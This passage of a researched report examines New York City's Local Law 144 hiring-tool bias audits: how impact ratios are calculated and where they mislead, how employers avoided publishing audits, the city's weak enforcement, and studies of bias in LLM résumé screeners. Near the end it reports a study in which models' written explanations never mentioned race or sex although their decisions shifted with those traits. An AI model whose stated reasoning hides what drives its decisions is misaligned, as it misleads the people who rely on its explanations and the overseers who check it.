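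The 53 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because each audit contains many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite *Null Compliance*, which found that 96 percent of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 percent of audits would have at least one. Real ratios are not independent, and some audits leave out small groups, but the calculation shows that the 53 and 96 percent figures can both be true. A single low ratio, especially for a small group, is weak evidence of a biased tool.

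Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Where the audits gave the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues applied their formula and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to one group. They acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Both percentages measure how many of the published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools broke it.

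The source of the data was often a problem too. Historical data was used in 75 percent of the reports and test data in 16 percent, and the type was unclear in the other 9 percent. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator as its test data. With enough applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1.0, whatever the real tool does. Another audit's test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

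Reports based on historical data often did not show how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Employers that use the same tool can set different cutoffs, so a ratio pooled across employers may not be accurate for any of them. Some results also appeared more than once without explanation. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the video-interview vendor HireVue seem to include results from the same analyses. All the duplicates came from DCI's audits, and all but one concerned HireVue tools. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause of every duplicate, and pooling that the law allows may explain many of them. Still, an applicant who reads Pfizer's audit can't tell whether the results describe Pfizer's own use of the tool.

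The auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. By the city's definition it cannot exceed 1, because the denominator is the highest rate, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where DCI combined the data in a way that sometimes left a group other than the one with the highest rate as the comparison group. So this figure reflects one firm's method more than a widespread mistake. In some other tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

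Some auditors and vendors nonetheless drew strong conclusions. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. A dashboard for another tool, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. A vendor wrote that an audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

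### The four-fifths rule as a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so readers choose their own, usually 0.8. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) argues that this rule of thumb is too crude to show which tools need a closer look.

The impact ratio's first weakness is that it ignores the number of people involved. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance would produce a gap of two or more people about half the time. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is higher, at 0.84, even though 800 fewer women advance and chance would almost never produce such a gap. The federal guidelines address part of this problem. Their text, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), allows agencies to consider evidence from a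 longer period or from similar uses elsewhere when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Pooling records across employers follows the same logic, so it is not simply a loophole.

Watkins and Chen (2024) argue that computer scientists have mistaken the four-fifths rule for the whole of disparate impact law. A bias audit does not cover the later steps of a court case, which deal with business justification and less discriminatory alternatives. A tool that picked applicants at random would have excellent impact ratios despite being useless for hiring, and an accurate test of a skill the job requires might have poor ones.

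The ratio can also mislead when being selected is bad for the applicant, as with two HackerRank tools in the New York audits that look for plagiarism and analyze images. Suppose a plagiarism detector flags 2 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. It clears 98 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second, and the ratio of those rates, 0.92, looks acceptable. But the second group is five times as likely to be accused of cheating. Gerchick and colleagues left both HackerRank tools out of their analysis of ratios.

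Raghavan and Kim also worry that developers may game the test by building models to satisfy it. They recommend combining several measures and using information available during development as well as the finished model's results.

### Other measures and the case for a simple one

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements for the median ratio. Both calculate the impact ratio at every possible cutoff, from passing everyone to passing no one. The first takes the average:

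average ratio = mean of the impact ratio over all cutoffs

The second counts how often the ratio is acceptable:

share of fair cutoffs = share of all cutoffs at which the impact ratio is at least 0.8

Under Predictor 3, candidates of two or more races had a median ratio of 0.85 but an acceptable ratio at only 65 percent of cutoffs. Filippi and colleagues suggest a pass mark of 0.8 for both measures.

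In Filippi and colleagues' data, neither the average ratio nor the share of fair cutoffs is clearly better than the median. The average ratio for that group was 0.83, so it also missed the gap at the company's real cutoff, and the one under Predictor 5. The share of fair cutoffs caught both gaps, but it also flagged Asian and white candidates under Predictor 2, whose ratios at the real cutoff were 0.91 and 0.97. Filippi and colleagues accept that an auditor should use the cutoff if it is known, and they intend their measures for tools without one. For recruiters who read down a ranked list, they point to measures of rank, since a candidate in 100th place has almost no chance.

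*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking individual decisions instead of group totals. A counterfactual check tests whether the decision about an applicant would have changed if some detail had been different. This could help a recruiter find applications that deserve a second look. The paper presents its method as compatible with New York's ratios. Its experiments used public research datasets, so they do not yet show how the method would work on an employer's own applicants.

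The simple ratio has advantages. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the four-fifths rule as intuitive and simple to calculate, though it also finds many ambiguities in how people define and use it. Hilliard and colleagues say that a standard threshold makes audits easier to interpret, even though employers may not use the median in practice. A fixed formula also limits an auditor's freedom to pick the most flattering measure. For Predictor 3, an auditor who could choose among the median ratio, the average ratio and the share of fair cutoffs would find a good result for candidates of two or more races on two of the three.

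That is a good argument for requiring one common number, but not for requiring only that number. The city could keep the median ratio and also require the ratio at the employer's actual cutoff, which would require the employer to provide only one more fact. A pooled audit has no single cutoff, so each employer with enough applicants would have to report a ratio from its own records. Applicants could then see how the tool affects hiring at the company they are applying to.

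## How employers and the city carried out New York's law

More informative ratios would help applicants only at employers that publish them, and few employers in New York have published any. One reason is how the city defined the tools that Local Law 144 covers.

### Which tools count

The city council passed the law in the last month of Bill de Blasio's term as mayor. According to New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), it used a "message of necessity", which lets members vote on a bill without the usual waiting period. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and DCWP had to define substantial assistance.

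DCWP took two rounds of public comment and postponed enforcement twice. One online hearing crashed because so many people wanted to be heard, according to Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article in the Cybersecurity Law Report. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, the agency's commissioner at the time, told the council that DCWP had also met with auditors, business groups and civil rights groups, and had tried to balance the needs of businesses against the rights of applicants.

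Under the final rule of April 2023, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Civil liberties groups had opposed this wording, but the clause about weight stayed in. NYCLU (2023), the New York branch of the ACLU, argued that the clause went beyond the law's intent and would leave out many tools. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the research institute Data & Society, also called the draft definition too narrow. Some of the institute's staff later worked on *Null Compliance*, the main study of whether employers obeyed the law.

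Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, years of experience and a recruiter's rating. If the score counts for 34 percent and the other two for 33 percent each, the law applies. If the score counts for 32 percent and the others for 34 percent each, it doesn't, though hardly any applicant's ranking would change. With ten criteria, a score that counts for 11 percent could be enough to bring the employer under the law. Coverage under this clause depends on whether the score has the largest weight, which is a poor guide to how much it influences the result.

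An employer that has no written weights for its hiring factors has to describe its own process, and it has an obvious reason to call the score one factor among several.

Software can also reject applicants before anyone reads their applications. K.C. Halm, a lawyer whom Fleischer-Black interviewed, said that if a tool discards most applications and leaves 30 for people to read, the employer has arguably relied on the software alone. Jey Kumarasamy, another lawyer, said that in many cases recruiters won't read all of the lowest-ranked applications. If Halm is right, some employers that consider themselves exempt are breaking the law.

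An employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell the city or give a reason, and *Null Compliance* points out that the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision. Two employers can use the same product while only one has it audited and notifies applicants.

*Null Compliance* acknowledges that the narrow definition gives employers a reason to rely less on scores. It still recommends replacing it with one that covers any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. That would require audits from some employers who barely look at the scores, but an outsider could then tell who is covered.

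### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* covered 391 employers drawn at random from a list of 511. The researchers compiled the list from employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, leading internship providers, and employers they had already identified in a pilot search, leaving out firms with no presence near New York. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked everything the students had flagged.

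Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice to applicants. Among all 391 employers, including the 124 with no current opening in the city, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

Even these low figures may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers deliberately put the employers from their pilot search on their list, and that search had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were among the 511, about 11 would have ended up in the sample by chance (14 × 391 ÷ 511), more than half of the 18.

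The students probably missed some documents, however. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often gave up. The researchers learned of two audits only when they wrote to the employers. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

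The researchers call the result "null compliance" because a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law. They list seven possible explanations with different legal consequences.

| Why a searcher might find nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
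| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It had an audit done and chose not to post it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Fleischer-Black cites studies suggesting that about 75 percent of large companies use automated hiring tools. At that rate, about 200 of the 267 employers would use one, and the 14 with audits would be 7 percent of those. But the researchers know of no reliable estimate of how many employers use such tools, and surveys count many products that the law doesn't cover, so the true compliance rate could be several times higher.

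The researchers and Consumer Reports, a consumer organization, then surveyed the employers directly. They sent 387 emails and got 26 completed surveys, in which 23 employers said the law did not apply to them. With so few responses, this proportion may be unrepresentative, but it shows how readily employers conclude that they are exempt.

Some employers had misread the rule. Several statements that the students mistook for notices told applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt a tool from the law. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool.

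### Audits that employers shelved, withheld or took down

Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients put their audits aside once the final rule came out. They said people were involved enough in their decisions that the software did not outweigh other factors. White had a reason to complain because he had lost work, but he was also in a position to know. His account is the most direct evidence that the definition itself reduced the number of audits.

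Lawyers described two other ways of avoiding publication. Some employers discussed dropping the software for New York jobs only. Others may have interpreted "publish" to mean showing the audit to candidates, though that interpretation is hard to reconcile with the duty to post a summary on the employer's website.

Some employers seem to have paid for an audit and then withheld it. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had clients who did this even though the law covered their tool. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise clients that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence a plaintiff could use. A penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and the total could be larger because the law does not say whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts separately. An employer that expects no inspection can still treat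 the penalty as close to zero, whereas anyone who wants to sue can use a published impact ratio of 0.6.

That would help to explain why all but nine of the 386 ratios in the study were at least 0.8, although auditors said many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken its audit down before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had later removed them.

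Not every employer hid poor numbers. Fleischer-Black compared five of the earliest published audits.

| Employer | Applications the audit covered | Lowest ratio reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million, pooled from several employers | 0.82 |
| The Hartford | 140 for one job and 136 for another | 0.33 |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 |

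The Hartford's lowest ratios came from groups of fewer than ten applicants, and its auditor warned that such ratios "may be volatile or meaningless." So the early audits do not show that The Hartford's tool was worse than Morgan Stanley's. Some employers were still willing to post ratios that a journalist could easily misread. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio below 0.8 in more than half of the 116 audits they had collected by November 2024. Because some employers withheld results, the public record probably looks better than the tools are, but nobody knows by how much.

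Some employers gave up the software. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs based in New York. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that clients had described abandoning AI tools as one result of the law. Some worried about what would replace the tools, since private equity firms and investment banks have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. If a bank drops its résumé screener and returns to alumni referrals, it stops publishing an impact ratio, and its applicants may become less diverse.

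### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest published account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells bias audits, including those of The Hartford and Frito-Lay, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. Its account agrees on the main findings with those of two law firms, which also sell compliance advice.

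The state auditors interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures and posed as members of the public, calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring software. Three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

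DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. That fits Mayuga's June 2025 statement that the agency had not received a significant number. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance even with a working phone line, because an applicant whose employer fails to send a notice usually cannot know that software scored the application.

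DCWP had done one review on its own initiative. It checked 32 companies whose audits had appeared in publications from Cornell and the ACLU, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper reports that DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

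The 17 violations were potential ones that DCWP has not confirmed, and one company could account for several. More importantly, all 32 companies had published an audit. Neither the agency nor the state auditors examined an employer that had posted nothing, so publishing nothing was the surest way to avoid this kind of scrutiny.

Published accounts disagree on whether DCWP could have investigated without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no power to do so. Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors concluded the agency may look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. The agency's review of 32 companies suggests that the auditors are right, at least about its power to review what employers publish.

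### The agency's reply

DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources is credible. Mayuga had told the council in June 2025 that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new money for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

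The point about evidence is weaker, because the agency had hardly looked for violations. Still, nobody else has shown that violations are widespread. The students' search could not have shown this, and the state auditors' 17 cases come from a group too small and unusual to represent the city's employers.

DCWP accepted ten of the state auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to write clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff to handle them and track each complaint to its conclusion. It also promised to consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

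According to Timko and Schmidt, the city declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors had identified, though it might look at some of them. These refusals matter more than the promises because a better complaint system will do little for applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about, and only an active search would reach the employers that have posted nothing.

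### What changed in 2026

New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put Samuel Levine in charge of DCWP at the start of the year. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In May, he told the council that the agency had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history, with more positions to come through 2029 (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*).

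Levine's testimony lists the year's enforcement at length, including $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules, but it does not mention Local Law 144. The agency may find the hiring law less attractive to enforce. It can calculate what an underpaid courier is owed and announce that it won the money back, but a missing bias audit has no identifiable victim to compensate.

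The agency may be shifting its attention to AI. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities, notes its new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. But there seems to be no public record so far of a penalty under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if the agency carried out the state auditors' recommendations.

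In May, city council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints about hiring, housing and credit. Hoodline reports that the office could recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties itself.

### How the record compares with the predictions

During the 1980s OFCCP inspected more contractors while cutting staff and imposing fewer penalties, and the effect on who became a manager mostly disappeared. New York's enforcement started out weaker. OFCCP's officials obtained a firm's plan and records, and they could inspect firms that didn't want to be inspected. DCWP's one review consisted mainly of checking documents that employers had chosen to post. This comparison covers only how the two agencies worked, however. Researchers could see the decline of the 1980s in twenty years of workforce data, but no such data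 exists on the applicants whom New York's tools have scored.

The theory of symbolic compliance led to more specific predictions, and some of them can already be checked.

| Prediction | Record so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide that the law does not cover them | 23 of the 26 that answered a survey said so, and some shelved audits after the final rule | Borne out, though some employers were probably right |
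| Professionals exaggerate the legal danger | In January 2026 an audit firm and a law firm told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, and no public penalty seems to have followed | Partly borne out |
| Auditors sell reassurance | Some auditors declared that tools had "passed", but more than half of published audits had a ratio below 0.8 | Mixed |
| The cheapest acceptable audit becomes the standard one | Most reports gave the required rates and ratios with little explanation | Borne out so far |
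| Employers adopt visible measures to show good faith | Few posted audits, and at least two took them down | Not borne out |
| Courts accept a completed audit as a defense | No known ruling | Too early to test |
| Audits without consequences do not change hiring | No data on who was hired | Cannot be tested with the records available |

The prediction about visible measures failed in New York. Earlier employers willingly showed judges their equal-opportunity offices and training courses, but a bias audit puts numbers on an employer's own website that might help someone suing it. New York employers therefore did less than symbolic compliance would require. If a future law made a completed audit a defense in court, employers would have a reason to display their audits, and the older pattern could return.

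Both firms worded their warnings about legal danger carefully, and WilmerHale's account of the agency under Levine suggests that those warnings may still prove right.

### Whether the law changed any tool or hiring decision

No published study seems to show that Local Law 144 made a hiring tool fairer or changed who got a job. *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can tell from what employers publish whether it did. No one collects the audits centrally or counts the employers that use covered tools, so a rise in the average published ratio could mean that the tools had improved or that employers with bad results had stopped posting.

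Even a single tool is hard to follow over time. Suppose its ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 one year and 0.85 the next. The vendor may have fixed a problem. But if the auditor pooled records from several employers, an employer with poor results may have left the pool, or the jobs may have attracted different applicants. The published summary would look the same in each case.

The remaining evidence is testimony that some employers stopped using software in New York and that audits prompted discussion inside others. *Null Compliance* suggests that these discussions are the law's most likely route to changing anything, because employers have to pause, measure and consider whether they need the tool. That is plausible, but it applies only to employers that went through an audit, and dropping a tool would reduce discrimination only if the recruiters who took over its work were less biased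 than the software.

The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, enacted as Local Law 25 of 2026, now requires an official study and report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. To show whether Local Law 144 worked, the city would need records from employers that have never posted an audit. Neither the students nor the state auditors had such records.

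## Where hiring software differs from managers

The evidence on compliance reviews, lawsuits and diversity programs is about managers, but New York's law regulates software. If a biased program is much easier to correct than a biased manager, even a weakly enforced law could do some good.

### The case that software is easier to correct

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that discrimination can be easier to detect in software than in managers. A manager who turned down a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, so a court has to infer it. An investigator can rerun a program on the same application with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes.

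Software can also leave better records. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish a "trainer", which learns from past data, from the "screener" it produces to score applicants. If the company kept its records, an investigator can check which data the trainer used and what its designers set it to predict, such as sales revenue. With the right rules, investigators could also see each case in which a recruiter overrode a score.

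Sendhil Mullainathan compares two of his studies in *Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people*, a 2019 newspaper column reprinted in Deccan Herald. For the 2004 résumé test, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing fictitious applications and waiting for calls. The second study examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers only had to feed it patient records and compare its results for equally sick Black and white patients.

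The health-care program used past spending to measure sickness, and because society spends less on Black patients, it underestimated their needs. Removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who receive extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype of a fix. Because the program had affected roughly 100 million people, a single correction could reach far more people than retraining one hospital's staff. Similarly, the face-analysis companies named in *Gender Shades* released better versions within about seven months.

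A program also doesn't resent being checked, and resentment is the usual explanation for why compulsory diversity training backfired. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a program has no ulterior motives, though the people who build it may.

Their argument depends on regulation, and they want the law to require companies to store training data and every other component of a system for examination. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan also asks for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors. New York's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires no access to the tool or its training data, and it came with no new money for enforcement.

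### What employers still decide

Employers make many of the choices that determine what hiring software does. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows this with nearly 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. For each job, the employer chose at least 50 current employees as examples of success, and the vendor trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database.

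On average, pymetrics' models recommended about 58 percent of applicants. Employers decided how to use the results, and some asked for three or five categories instead of two. Employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for demographic data, and race is missing for 60 percent of applicants.

Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each position separately. In 136 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 17.6 percent, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Correcting for the number of positions tested lowered the share to 10.6 percent. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with such a gap.

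The vendor had tried to remove these gaps from every model it built. A tool can therefore pass the vendor's checks and a pooled audit and still screen out Black applicants at particular employers.

A hiring software vendor's mistakes, like its corrections, can affect many employers at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the story of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

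In the pymetrics data, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if the ten decisions were independent, about 0.02 percent (0.418¹⁰) would have received none.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because people who keep getting rejected keep applying. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models would recommend applicants for jobs they had not applied to. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model, but an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

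Researchers found no tendency for human employers to reject the same applicants in Kline and colleagues' matched-applicant data. But those applicants were fictitious and similar by design, so employers had less reason to agree on whom to reject. Using different hiring software vendors may only partly reduce shared rejections, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

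Responsibility is also split between vendor and employer. Pymetrics, a vendor, held the models and the game data, while the employer chose the training examples and decided what to do with the scores. If a job's impact ratio were 0.7, the vendor could blame the examples and the employer could blame the model. Local Law 144 puts a duty only on the employer, which may be unable to retrain the tool or see how it works.

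At least one federal court has held that a vendor, as the employer's agent, can also be liable for a hiring decision, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Some newer statutes explicitly divide duties between vendor and deployer.

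### Language models as résumé screeners

Employers can now use general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read résumés. Researchers can run matched-applicant tests on these models with far less effort than on employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving each candidate a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates whose only difference was a distinctively Black or white name. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

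| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | n.s. | 5.80 in favor of women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favor of Black names | 1.85 in favor of women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favor of Black names | 0.84 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
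| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | n.s. | n.s. |

Only the 2023 model favored white names or men. Of the thirteen later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the twelve later models tested for sex favored women. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies overcorrected the bias in the original data when they trained their models further, and then moved toward neutrality. That is plausible, but only one of the models is from before 2024.

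Most of the gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B approved about 42 percent of applicants, so its three-point gap implies an impact ratio of about 0.93 for white names. But Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25 percent, and its ratio for men would be about 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The results may also depend on the set-up, since GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test.

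The text an employer adds to a prompt can considerably change how much bias a model shows. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models with simple prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added text an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black or female candidates, although the warnings against bias were still in the prompt.

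GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included text about Meta. The gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent. The written explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. A vendor could therefore test a model honestly, find no bias and sell it to an employer whose prompt produces a large gap.

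Karvonen and Marks also found a correction that no one could apply to a manager. Inside a language model, long lists of numbers called activations represent the text it is reading. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers differ between, for example, Black and white candidates, and moved every candidate to the midpoint:

new activation = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction that separates the groups, and *b* is the midpoint between them. This method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test but lowered scores on a standard knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

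Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a bias against women when they asked models to estimate salaries from résumés. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing only the candidate's sex (two options) and racial or ethnic group (six options) while keeping jobs, education and skills the same. They tested five mostly older models, prompting each to act as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female ones, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Differences by race were less consistent.

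Part of the gap came from wording. The female versions used words such as "empathetic", while the male versions used words such as "decisive". In a smaller test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues changed the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

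Both this study and Gao and colleagues' test included GPT-4o-mini. The model was more likely to approve women for a phone screen and estimated lower salaries for them. A New York bias audit could detect the first gap but would not measure the second. Neither study tested a product sold to employers, so the results show how easily these biases can arise but not how common they are in actual hiring.

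### How recruiters use the recommendations

Many employers say that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States had four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. Participants saw either no recommendations or recommendations from a simulated AI with a known bias.

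For well-paid jobs, participants without recommendations favored white candidates 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, participants favored white candidates about as often as it did. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted toward them.

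The participants were not professional recruiters, and the strongest biases were deliberately extreme. Wilson and colleagues also excluded about a third of the trials, partly because of an error in the recommendations. Still, the shifts are so large that human review alone seems a weak safeguard. In a Brookings commentary, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the same team argues that policies calling for human involvement fall short for this reason.

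Professional recruiters did better in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analyzed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The search results hid names, photographs and sex. For each job, a program recommended 100 people, and the recruiter could choose whether to consult the list. The study calculated what is in effect an impact ratio for women.

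| Who chose the candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the jobs may have differed. The ratios also compare the people chosen with everyone in the database, not just the qualified ones, so a month with many vacancies in male-dominated trades would lower the ratios. The small difference between the two groups of recruiters is therefore uncertain.

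Wilson and colleagues' participants could choose only from the five résumés in front of them, while the Danish recruiters could look for more candidates and typically contacted about 20 people per job. An audit of the Danish program alone would have found a ratio of 0.70, although the recruiters who used it reached 0.85. In other firms, recruiters could make a good program's results worse.

### What the law lets a firm correct

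Suppose a tool passes applicants who score 70 or more, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7. The employer could raise the ratio immediately by lowering the pass mark for women to 66, but that would almost certainly be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before the Act, some state employment offices converted applicants' aptitude scores into percentiles within their own racial group.

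Throwing out the results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. A mostly white group of firefighters sued and won. As *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) explains, the Supreme Court held that the city had acted because of race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

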